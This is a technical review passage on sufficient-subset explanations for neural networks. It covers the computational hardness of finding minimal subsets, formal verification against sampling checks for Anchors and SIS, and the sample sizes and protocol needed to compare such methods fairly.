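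Bassan, Eliav and Gur proved that finding the smallest sufficient subset is NP-complete for ReLU networks, even under the baseline test. Checking one subset with that test is easy, but the number of possible subsets grows exponentially with the number of input features.

A link to the clique problem shows why no shortcut is likely. The clique problem asks whether a group of n people contains k who all know each other, and no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. To turn it into an explanation problem, give each person one yes/no feature. Let the input be all ones and the baseline all zeros, and build a network that outputs yes in two situations:

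- at least k features are 1, and the people they stand for all know each other
- every feature is 1

ReLU neurons can do this easily. For example, ReLU(u + v − 1) equals 1 only if u and v are both 1, so the network can subtract a large penalty for each pair of strangers. A subset then passes the baseline test only if it is a group of at least k mutual acquaintances or contains everyone. For k below n, the smallest sufficient subset has k features if such a group exists and n features if it doesn't. A fast method for finding the smallest sufficient subset would therefore also solve the clique problem.

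The same construction shows that even a rough approximation is hard. Add features that affect only the "every feature is 1" condition until there are N features in total. The smallest subset then has either k features or all N. A method that always came within a factor of N/n of the smallest size would return fewer than N features whenever the group exists, so its output would show whether the group exists. With N = n^100, which is still polynomial in n, that factor is N^0.99.

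The other two tests are harder because checking even one subset is difficult. The probabilistic test requires counting how many possible replacements preserve the prediction. For the robust test, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that the search can need exponentially many verifier checks, each of which is NP-hard.

### Networks built to be easier to explain

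Finding the smallest robust subset is practical for some special networks. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies models that give each feature its own small network, add up the outputs, and predict yes if the sum is at least zero.

Suppose the sum is 10.5, and changing the four features within the allowed range can lower it by at most 1, 2, 5 and 9. Freeing the first three lowers it by at most 8, so keeping only the fourth is enough. A search that started by freeing the fourth feature could then free only the first, so it would keep two features instead of one. Sorting the features by how much they can lower the sum, and freeing those with the smallest effect first, avoids this problem. The verifier only has to find the worst case for each small network and then check a few candidate subsets.

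On a home-equity credit dataset, the smallest explanations averaged 5.6 of 23 features, while the drop-one-at-a-time search averaged 9.5 or 15.6, depending on the order in which it tried features. On breast cancer data, the smallest explanations averaged 4.0 of 30 features, and the drop-one-at-a-time search averaged more than 16. That search was slower and usually hit its ten-minute limit on this data, so its explanations were probably not even subset-minimal.

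Additive models can't represent interactions between features. Refaeli and colleagues prove that the full difficulty returns once interactions are allowed, even if each involves at most a fixed number of features. The problem becomes manageable again if the interactions stay within small, separate groups of features, because the method can treat each group like a single feature. On each of nine tabular datasets, this gave smaller explanations than a search that drops one feature at a time. On the breast cancer dataset, explanations averaged 1.6% of the features, or about half a feature, so at least half of them must have been empty.

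### The pass rates of Anchors and SIS

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* tested both methods on 100 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. It used the MNIST network described above and small convolutional networks for the other two datasets. The table gives the share of subsets that passed the robust test and the average time per explanation. The last column shows the provable search that starts with a smaller network; the subsets it finds pass by construction.

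| Dataset | Range | Anchors | SIS | Provable search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 25%, 0.56 s | 22%, 323 s | 100%, 122 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 3%, 1.17 s | 0%, 554 s | 100%, 1,181 s |
| GTSRB | 0.01 | 17%, 0.14 s | 6%, 95 s | 100%, 10,235 s |

Anchors was far faster than the provable search on every dataset. SIS was not always faster, taking more than twice as long on MNIST.

These pass rates are low for such narrow ranges. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file. The researchers chose that value for CIFAR-10 because they found the network "not very robust". The SIS score of 0% implies that none of the 100 predictions was provably stable when every pixel could change within this range, because fixing a subset of pixels can't make a prediction less stable than fixing none.

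By the same argument, at most 22% of the MNIST predictions and 6% of the GTSRB predictions were provably stable without an explanation. Some or all of the subsets that passed may belong to these images, in which case the choice of pixels made no difference.

The paper gives no settings for Anchors or SIS. It also doesn't report whether the verifier found a counterexample for every failed subset or sometimes failed to find a proof. If inconclusive checks count as failures, the true pass rates could be higher.

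The GTSRB images come with outlines of the signs. On average, 93% of the pixels in the provable explanations lay inside these outlines, compared with 60% for Anchors. This suggests that the provable explanations were more focused on the sign, but it isn't evidence of faithfulness, because a network can also rely on the background.

### Checks that use samples instead of proofs

In their study of business processes, Bassan and colleagues report that fewer than 20% of the explanations from Anchors were sufficient. They describe the explanations as "verified", but the test drew random values for the features outside each explanation and didn't use a verifier. It covered predictions from the first 200 cases in each test set, with a limit of ten minutes per explanation.

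| Records | Searches that finished | Passed, of those finished | Passed, of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT helpdesk | 95.3% | 16.5% | 15.7% |
| Loan applications | 25.6% | 16.2% | 4.2% |
| IT incidents | 4.3% | 52.2% | 2.2% |
| Loan offers | 100% | 8.8% | 8.8% |

The 20% figure holds for all four datasets only if unfinished searches count as failures. For IT incidents, just over half of the explanations Anchors finished passed the check, slightly more than the 48% for the self-explaining network with standard settings. However, Anchors finished so few searches on that dataset that the comparison means little.

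The test also put Anchors at a disadvantage. Uniform random values can produce impossible records, such as an event with several activity types at once. The self-explaining network always kept each event's position in the sequence fixed, because the researchers consider a record with reordered events invalid. Anchors had no such rule, so its explanations could leave most positions free to change.

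The score also depends on the number of random draws, which the description of the test doesn't give. If a subset had to pass all 36 draws, for example, a score of 16% would be consistent with rules that just met the required precision of 0.95.

Sampling can also accept explanations that fail a formal check. In the work on additive models, Bassan and colleagues replaced each verifier check with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, then verified the resulting explanations. With a range of 0.5 on normalised features, only 31% passed on a loan-repayment dataset and 25% on the home-equity data. The sampled explanations were smaller, at 2.7 and 3.0 features instead of 3.8 and 5.6, because the search had dropped necessary features.

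A thousand samples can cover the range of one feature well, but not the combinations of many features. Trying every combination of just two values for each of 20 features takes more than a million samples. This experiment used the researchers' own sampling method, so its pass rates don't apply to Anchors or SIS, but it does show that a search based on samples can return too few features even when the model is simple.

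### Why the attack and the verifier disagree so much

On MNIST, 98% of the SIS subsets survived the attack in the direct comparison, but only 22% passed the verifier in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*. This gap is more puzzling because the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.12, twelve times as much as the verifier allowed, and a wider range makes the test harder to pass.

Differences between the networks probably explain part of the gap. The formal check used a deeper MNIST network than the direct comparison did, and a small, fragile CIFAR-10 network instead of a ResNet18. The subsets may also have differed in size, but *Explaining, Fast and Slow* doesn't report sizes for Anchors or SIS.

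The tests also err in opposite directions. An attack can give a score that is too high, while a verifier can give one that is too low if inconclusive checks count as failures. If both tests used the same subsets, network and range, the true pass rate would lie between them:

share proved sufficient ≤ true share ≤ share that survives the attack

The published figures can't be combined in this way because they come from different networks. The question should be answerable for MNIST, since the network in the direct comparison has only 192 hidden neurons. Verifiers have produced entire explanations, which take many checks each, for networks about half that size and a range of 0.2. Checking one finished subset takes much less work.

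### Do Anchors and SIS promise to pass?

Anchors looks for rules that preserve the prediction with high probability, and SIS looks for subsets that work with one set of replacement values. Neither method was designed for the robust test, so a subset can fail the formal check and still meet the guarantee of the method that produced it.

In the earlier linear model with 1,000 features, the first feature alone is an excellent anchor, but guaranteeing the prediction requires 250 more features. If every input were like this one, Anchors could return a correct rule each time without any of those rules passing a formal check.

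Small changes to an image can change the prediction even when random tests miss them. Suppose a score adds some of an image's 784 pixel values and subtracts the rest, and the prediction changes if the score falls by more than 1. Moving every pixel by 0.01 in the worst direction lowers the score by 7.84, while moving each by a random amount of up to 0.01 typically changes it by only about 0.16. Random tests would almost never find a change in the prediction, but a verifier would find one immediately.

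For SIS, checking the method's own promise takes one run of the model and doesn't require a verifier at all.

This defence is convincing as long as users know which kind of guarantee they are getting. It is weaker if someone treats an anchor as a rule without exceptions, or relies on it where an adversary can choose the input. A formal check is limited too, since it covers only changes within the stated range.

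### How large a network can verifiers handle?

Verified explanations have become much faster to compute. For a network that helps steer taxiing aircraft from camera images, *Explaining, Fast and Slow* reports an average of 36 seconds per explanation, compared with 8,815 seconds in a 2023 study. But the networks are still small by modern standards.

The largest network in these studies has about 230,000 activations (neurons that apply a ReLU) and 17.2 million parameters. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) computed explanations for it with their method, FaVeX. The number of activations largely determines how hard a network is to verify, and the table shows how the time per MNIST image rises with that number.

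| Network | Activations, about | Range | Pixels kept | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 10 neurons | 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 s |
| Two layers of 50 neurons | 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 s |
| Convolutional, 3 layers | 25,000 | 0.25 | 255 | 10 min |
| Convolutional, 7 layers | 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 74 min |

The times for the two convolutional networks depend on a relaxed definition of a minimal explanation. In the standard procedure, a pixel whose check times out stays fixed in later checks. FaVeX can instead mark it as "unknown" and let it vary, which makes counterexamples easier to find. The final explanation includes both the pixels with counterexamples and the unknown ones. For the largest network, it averaged 207 pixels with counterexamples and 249 unknown pixels, so more than half of it might be unnecessary.

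With the standard definition, the search on the largest network took about four hours per MNIST image and seven per CIFAR-10 image. No check produced a counterexample, so the search couldn't show that any of the pixels it kept was needed. These averages come from only three images per dataset, and the networks had special training that makes them easier to verify.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) saves time by dropping many pixels at once. However, two features can each be unnecessary on their own but not together. For example, if a model outputs yes when a or b is 1, and both are 1, changing either one leaves the output the same, but changing both can reverse it. FAME therefore calculates an upper limit on how much changing each pixel can weaken the prediction, and drops a group only if the total stays within the network's safety margin. It then recalculates the limits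 and repeats.

On a small residual network for CIFAR-10, with a range of 2/255, one round freed an average of 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels. Repeated rounds freed 476, but took about 32 minutes per image on an Nvidia A100. The full procedure adds a last step that should only increase that number, yet Boumazouza and colleagues report 241 freed pixels for it and don't explain the drop. The explanations kept an average of 54% of the image with repeated rounds and 76% with the full procedure. They are guaranteed to be sufficient, but not minimal. An exact method ran out of time or memory on the same network.

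None of these studies verified explanations for a ResNet50 or a BERT model. Attacks, random samples and fixed baselines are still the only available tests for the ImageNet and text results in the direct comparison.

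## How can size, faithfulness and runtime be compared on equal terms?

In a fair comparison, the methods select from the same features, return explanations that match in either size or faithfulness, and use the same amount of computation. The direct comparison used the same network and test throughout, but it met none of these three conditions.

### What counts as one feature

The 0.15% of the image that SIS kept on ImageNet is about 75 pixels in a 224 × 224 photograph. The 20.29% that Anchors kept might be ten superpixels out of fifty, though Bassan and colleagues don't state how many superpixels Anchors had to choose from. In this example, the SIS subset is 135 times smaller by area but more than seven times larger by number of features.

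Converting one unit into the other doesn't make the sizes comparable, because the result depends on where the pixels are. If the 75 pixels were scattered at random, they would touch about 39 of the 50 superpixels, which cover 78% of the photograph. If they were all on a dog's eye, they could fit in one superpixel, which covers 2%.

In the published pictures, Bassan and colleagues drew each ImageNet pixel together with the 5 × 5 block around it, because single pixels are too small to see. If these blocks don't overlap, a subset of 75 pixels fills 3.7% of the picture, 25 times the area that the faithfulness test kept. A reader who finds the picture convincing may be relying on pixels that were not part of the explanation.

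The experiment in which SST selected 2 × 2 pixel patches shows how much the unit matters. The table converts the results into feature counts.

| Dataset | Feature | Area kept | Features kept, about | Robust faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | pixel | 1.42% | 11 of 784 | 99.28% |
| MNIST | 2 × 2 patch | 4.26% | 8 of 196 | 90.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | pixel | 12.99% | 133 of 1,024 | 90.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 × 2 patch | 22.93% | 59 of 256 | 91.74% |

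On both datasets, explanations made of patches covered more area but contained fewer features than those made of single pixels. Bassan and colleagues conclude that single pixels gave better scores overall but that patches can be easier for people to understand. They compared the two only with SST, so nobody knows how SIS or gradient-based search would have done with patches, or Anchors with pixels.

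Methods that score every feature need another definition of size. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) use entropy in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*. They divide each feature's importance by the total to get a share s, then add up −s · log(s) over all features. An explanation that spreads its importance equally over k features has an entropy of log(k), so raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of features. For example, shares of 50%, 25% and 25% count as 2.8 features. This puts scores and subsets on one scale, but the scale still depends on the dataset. The study's datasets had between 4 and 1,776 features, so the highest possible entropy ranged from 1.4 to 7.5, and an average over datasets would mostly reflect those with many features.

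### Equal size, equal faithfulness or a full curve

Even when the methods use the same features, one can score higher on faithfulness by including more of them in its explanations. A researcher can control for this in three ways. The first is to fix the number of features and compare how often the prediction stays the same. The second is to let each method add features until the prediction stays the same, then compare the sizes. The third and most complete is to repeat the first comparison at many sizes and plot faithfulness against size for each method.

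These designs can lead to different conclusions on the toy model (a and b) or (c and d and e). All features are 1 in the original input, and coin flips replace the values of those outside the subset. Anchors first finds {a} or {b}, then {a, b}. SIS, with the unlucky tie-breaking described earlier, restores e, then d, then c.

| Features kept | Anchors | SIS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 34% |
| 1 | 56% | 44% |
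| 2 | 100% | 63% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% |

Anchors performs much better with two features, but the methods tie with three. If the prediction has to be certain, Anchors needs two features and SIS needs three. A study that tested only one size could report a large difference or none, depending on the size it chose.

SIS produces a curve most easily, because one run of BackSelect ranks all the features and so gives a subset of every size. Anchors builds the best rule of each length as it lengthens its rules, but the program would have to record these rules and continue past the first anchor. Gradient-based search is the hardest to use, because a single mask hardly distinguishes among the pixels it deletes. A curve therefore needs a separate search for each area, as in the fixed-area version by Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi.

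Testing a single ranking can also be a mistake, because one ranking may not contain the best subset of every size. Suppose the toy model gives a probability of 0.7 when only the first bracket is complete and 0.9 when only the second is. The best subset of two features is then {a, b} and the best subset of three is {c, d, e}. No ranking contains both, because the first three features of a ranking always include the first two. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* proves that optimising the whole curve gives the best subset of every size if the best subsets are nested, but says that nesting is arguably unrealistic for many real models. A method that searches separately at each size should therefore be allowed to return subsets that are not nested.

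### How the SIS paper matched its competitors

Carter and colleagues used both single-size designs when they introduced SIS. They compared SIS with integrated gradients, LIME and a simple perturbation method, which replaces one word at a time and ranks the words by how much the output falls. These three methods rank features but don't determine how many to include, so the researchers had to supply a stopping rule.

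In the equal-length test, the researchers took each competing method's top-ranked words, matching the median length of the SIS subsets for the same review, and ran the network on those words alone. The output often fell well short of the required 0.85, which SIS subsets reach by construction. On the DNA sequences, the competing methods' subsets also gave lower outputs than SIS subsets of the same length.

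In the equal-sufficiency test, the researchers applied FindSIS to each competing method's ranking, restoring words from the top until the output reached the threshold. Every subset therefore met it, and the test compared only their lengths. The table gives the median and maximum subset length as a share of the review, for networks that predicted three different ratings of a beer.

| Ranking | Aroma | Appearance | Palate |
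|---|---|---|---|
| SIS | 3.9% / 17.3% | 2.6% / 10.6% | 2.4% / 13.7% |
| One word at a time | 5.1% / 18.3% | 3.0% / 14.9% | 2.8% / 11.8% |
| LIME | 7.2% / 84.0% | 3.7% / 98.2% | 3.0% / 57.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 7.7% / 89.7% | 3.7% / 89.3% | 3.2% / 56.1% |

SIS had the shortest median each time, and all the differences were statistically significant. The maxima also matter, because medians don't show that LIME's ranking needed 98% of the text for at least one review. For palate, the one-word-at-a-time ranking had a slightly lower maximum than SIS.

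This is a better design than comparing each method's default output, because it separates the quality of the ranking from the choice of where to stop. It also makes the explanations the same size on every review, whereas equal averages can hide large differences on individual inputs. But the test favoured SIS in one respect, because it filled the missing words with average embeddings, as BackSelect does, while LIME built its ranking by deleting words.

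The two methods also used different amounts of computation. For a review of 100 words, BackSelect needs 5,050 runs of the network, and the one-word-at-a-time method needs 101. At the median lengths for aroma, the extra 4,949 runs shorten the explanation from about five words to four. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the user. A fair test would at least let the one-word-at-a-time method use as many runs as BackSelect to improve its subset.

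### When is one method better than another?

One method dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Someone who cares only about those scores has no reason to choose the dominated method. In the direct comparison on ImageNet, none of the three post-hoc methods dominates another, because each is best on one score.

That conclusion depends on the unit of size. If Anchors did keep ten superpixels and size means the number of features, Anchors beats SIS on all three measures on ImageNet, with fewer features (10 against 75), higher faithfulness (88.94% against 77.32%) and a shorter runtime (119 seconds against 262).

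Combining the scores into one number always produces a winner, but the weights decide which. Suppose the combined score is faithfulness minus w times size, both in percentage points. With the ImageNet results, the winner changes twice as w increases:

- below about 0.03, gradient-based search wins
- between 0.03 and 0.58, Anchors wins
- above 0.58, SIS wins

The weight w is the number of points of faithfulness a user would give up to make the explanation smaller by 1% of the image. A lender who has to defend a decision and a researcher looking for odd behaviour in a network could reasonably choose different values. SIS wins when w is set to 1, even though that value looks neutral. Publishing the separate scores lets readers apply their own weights.

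*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel) sets out to compare nine methods on faithfulness, complexity and inference time, but its result tables omit complexity, so only the other two can be compared. Faithfulness is measured as the area under the Insertion curve minus the area under the Deletion curve. On average over four ImageNet networks, the study's own method, Ra-NEM, was both the most faithful and the fastest. On one of those networks, VGG16, it came only fifth in faithfulness, and four of the nine methods were undominated, meaning that no other method was both more faithful and faster.

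| Method on VGG16 | Faithfulness | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM, a trained explainer | 0.395 | 0.002 |
| Grad-CAM++, which uses gradients at an inner layer | 0.502 | 0.013 |
| IBA, which adds noise to hide unimportant information | 0.522 | 0.358 |
| RISE, which tests randomly masked images | 0.532 | 16.6 |

RISE takes 46 times as long as IBA for a gain of 0.01. The times exclude the 980 seconds spent training Ra-NEM for this network, which is enough time to produce 59 explanations with RISE or about 75,000 with Grad-CAM++.

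The study also included gradient-based search with the area fixed at 10%. On VGG16 it scored 0.474 in 3.9 seconds, so both Grad-CAM++ and IBA dominate it. This result is little evidence about sufficient subsets, because the method searched for the best tenth of the image, while the score covers every size from nothing to the full image. Møller and colleagues acknowledge that comparing such methods with ones that rank every feature may introduce bias.

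Pereira and colleagues report complexity, faithfulness and robustness for LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation on 32 tabular datasets, but none of their five metrics measures runtime. They found that explanation quality depended mainly on the dataset and was not consistently related to how well the model predicted. A ranking from a few datasets may therefore not hold for others.

### Giving every search the same budget

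Any search can improve its result by trying more subsets, so a slow method may look better only because it tried more of them. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase and colleagues removed this advantage by limiting each method, typically to 1,000 passes through the model. They also fixed the share of words that an explanation could keep. They compared several search methods with LIME, Anchors and integrated gradients on six text classification datasets.

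One of their methods adapts gradient-based search to text. It gives each word a weight and adjusts the weights using gradients, as Fong and Vedaldi did, but it tests only subsets in which every word is fully kept or fully removed. This avoids the cut-off problem described earlier.

The most useful control was random search, which draws subsets of the permitted size at random and returns the best one. It uses no information about the model beyond the scores of the subsets it has tried. If a share q of all subsets of that size would pass, then N random draws find at least one with probability

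1 − (1 − q)^N

With 1,000 random draws, the chance of finding at least one subset that passes exceeds 95% even if only 3 subsets in 1,000 would pass. Random search is especially strong on short texts. A 25-word text has only 2,300 three-word subsets, so 1,000 draws without repeats cover 43% of them.

Parallel local search, which Hase and colleagues introduced, was the only method that consistently beat random search. Anchors and the gradient search did not. Parallel local search starts from several random subsets of words and repeatedly swaps a kept word for a removed one, keeping the swap if the score improves. It improved sufficiency by up to 5.4 points and comprehensiveness by up to 17 points over the second-best method.

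Anchors may score poorly partly because it uses many passes to test each rule. Even a perfect rule needs about 59 samples by the simple bound given earlier, so 1,000 passes can certify at most 16 rules. With the same number of passes, a search with one fixed replacement can test 1,000 different subsets. Anchors also looks for rules with broad coverage, which the sufficiency score does not measure. The result therefore shows that Anchors is a weak optimiser of this particular score, not that its rules are useless.

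The experiment did not include SIS. Plain BackSelect would finish within 1,000 passes only for texts of up to 44 words. For longer texts, it would need larger features or a version that removes several words at once, and either change could affect its ranking.

More computation doesn't guarantee a better explanation. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* compares post-hoc methods with a forecasting model that outputs its own explanation. Methods that optimise a mask for each input used 500 steps but scored more than 0.5 lower on fidelity than the model's own explanation. Occlusion, which only hides parts of the input and measures how the output changes, was the most faithful post-hoc method and needed between 56 and 168 forward passes. On a GPU, it took only about as long as 46 separate passes, presumably because the GPU processed many at once.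 A fair comparison should therefore report both the number of passes and the time.

### Matched token counts for language models

The unit problem also arises with language models, where an explanation can consist of single tokens (words or pieces of words), pairs of tokens, or pairs of longer phrases. The top three phrase pairs may contain twenty tokens, compared with three for the top three single tokens. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) therefore gives every method the same number of distinct tokens for each input. It bases that number on the phrase-pair explanations because they usually contain the most tokens. The study then checks whether the model's prediction stays the same when only those tokens remain, and averages the result over explanations of different lengths.

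This test applies the equal-size design at many sizes, and it would work for Anchors and SIS too. However, the phrase pairs determine which sizes the test covers. If the top pair already has eight tokens, the test doesn't show whether a single-token method could have preserved the prediction with two tokens.

Large language models make two of the earlier problems worse. Plain BackSelect would need about two million model runs to explain one 2,000-token prompt. Treating 100 sentences as the features would reduce this to 5,050 runs, but the explanation could then point only to whole sentences. When the output is free text instead of a class, the researcher also has to decide when two answers count as the same. All methods have to use the same rule, because a loose rule lets small subsets pass and a strict one rejects almost everything. The MAnchors test on Llama 2, a model from 2023, compared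 only two versions of Anchors, and its outputs were a fixed pair of labels rather than free text.

### How many images does a comparison need?

On ImageNet, gradient-based search scored 90.92% and Anchors 88.94%, but both scores would vary if the researchers drew different images. If each method is scored on its own random sample of n images, the gap between two scores p₁ and p₂ is just large enough to be significant at the 95% level when

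n = 1.96² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For these two scores, n is about 1,770 images per method, which is still too few to detect the difference reliably. If the true scores were exactly 88.94% and 90.92%, the observed gap would be smaller than the true one about half the time, and the study would then miss the difference. Detecting it four times in five takes about 3,600 images per method.

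Scoring both methods on the same images usually reduces these numbers, because an image whose prediction is easy to change tends to fail for both. Only the images on which one method passes and the other fails affect the gap. If d is the share of such images, the formula becomes

n = 1.96² · [d − (p₁ − p₂)²] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Images on which the methods disagree | Images needed for significance | Images needed to detect the gap four times in five |
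|---|---|---|
| 18% (as with independent samples) | 1,770 | 3,600 |
| 10% | 980 | 2,000 |
| 5% | 490 | 990 |

The two averages don't determine d, so a study has to publish the result for each image or at least the number of disagreements.

Small samples also limit the formal checks, because the verifier study used only 100 images per dataset. On MNIST, the 3-point gap between Anchors (25%) and SIS (22%) has a margin of error of about 12 points if the samples are treated as independent, so the gap is too small to rank the two methods. On the traffic signs, the 11-point gap between 17% and 6% has a margin of about 9 points, so the difference is probably real.

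A gap that is not statistically significant doesn't show that two methods are equal. In *GRAIL*'s tests on heartbeat recordings, the fast explainer scored 0.052 below the slow calculation it imitates on one dataset, and the difference was highly significant. On another, the gap was 0.124, more than twice as large, but it was not significant because the test had only 20 samples.

Testing more images doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. Møller and colleagues retrained Ra-NEM five times for the same ResNet50, and its faithfulness ranged from 0.581 to 0.602. Their main result for that network was 0.607, higher than all five. All six results beat RISE's 0.568, by between 0.013 and 0.039. SST also needs repeated training runs, because its subset sizes varied much more between runs.

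### A protocol for a fair comparison

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that feature scores are meaningful only together with the assumptions behind them, such as what a missing feature means and what the input is compared with. It proposes a ten-item reporting checklist for methods that score every feature. A comparison of Anchors, SIS and gradient-based search needs similar rules. The following settings would suit ImageNet photographs.

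1. **Model.** Run all three methods on the same trained network, and repeat the study on a second network with a different design. If SST is included, run the three methods on the SST network as well as the standard one.
2. **Features.** Divide every photograph into the same 14 × 14 grid of patches, which gives 196 features. Repeat the study with a 7 × 7 grid to see whether the ranking of the methods changes. Report both the number of patches and the area.
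3. **Replacements.** Run each search once with its usual replacement values and once with a blurred copy for all three. With a fixed copy, Anchors needs only one run of the model per rule, because every sample is the same. Score the subsets with the blurred copy and with a replacement that no search used, such as patches from other photographs. For text, state exactly how words disappear. Hase and colleagues point out that blocking the model's attention to a word leaves the other words in their original positions, whereas deleting it doesn't.
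4. **Tuning.** Try the same number of settings for each method on a separate set of photographs. Publish the chosen settings, including the confidence threshold for SIS, the precision and shortlist for Anchors, and the game and cut-off for gradient-based search.
5. **Sizes.** Score subsets of 2, 4, 10, 20, 40 and 98 patches, and also record the smallest subset that passes for each photograph. Test the final subset, never the weighted mask.
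6. **Controls.** Include the empty set, random subsets of each size, and a random search with the same budget as the other methods.
7. **Budget.** Save each method's best subset after 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 forward passes, and count a backward pass by the time it takes on the same machine. The largest budget covers a complete run of BackSelect, which takes 19,306 passes on this grid. Report seconds too, with the batch size and hardware.
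8. **Time-outs.** Keep every photograph in all the averages. If a search has found no sufficient subset when its budget runs out, count the full image as its explanation and the whole budget as its runtime.
9. **Intervals.** Use the same 4,000 photographs for all methods and publish every pass and failure. If two methods disagree on 10% of the photographs, the margin of error for the gap is about one point. Repeat the searches that involve chance with several random starts, and name the main comparison before running it.

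The searches are practical to run and would take about seven hours for one network and one set of replacement values. Three methods, each using 20,000 passes on each of 4,000 photographs, need 240 million passes, and Bassan and colleagues report roughly 10^-4 seconds per pass for SST on ImageNet. Training the SST network took them more than ten times as long.
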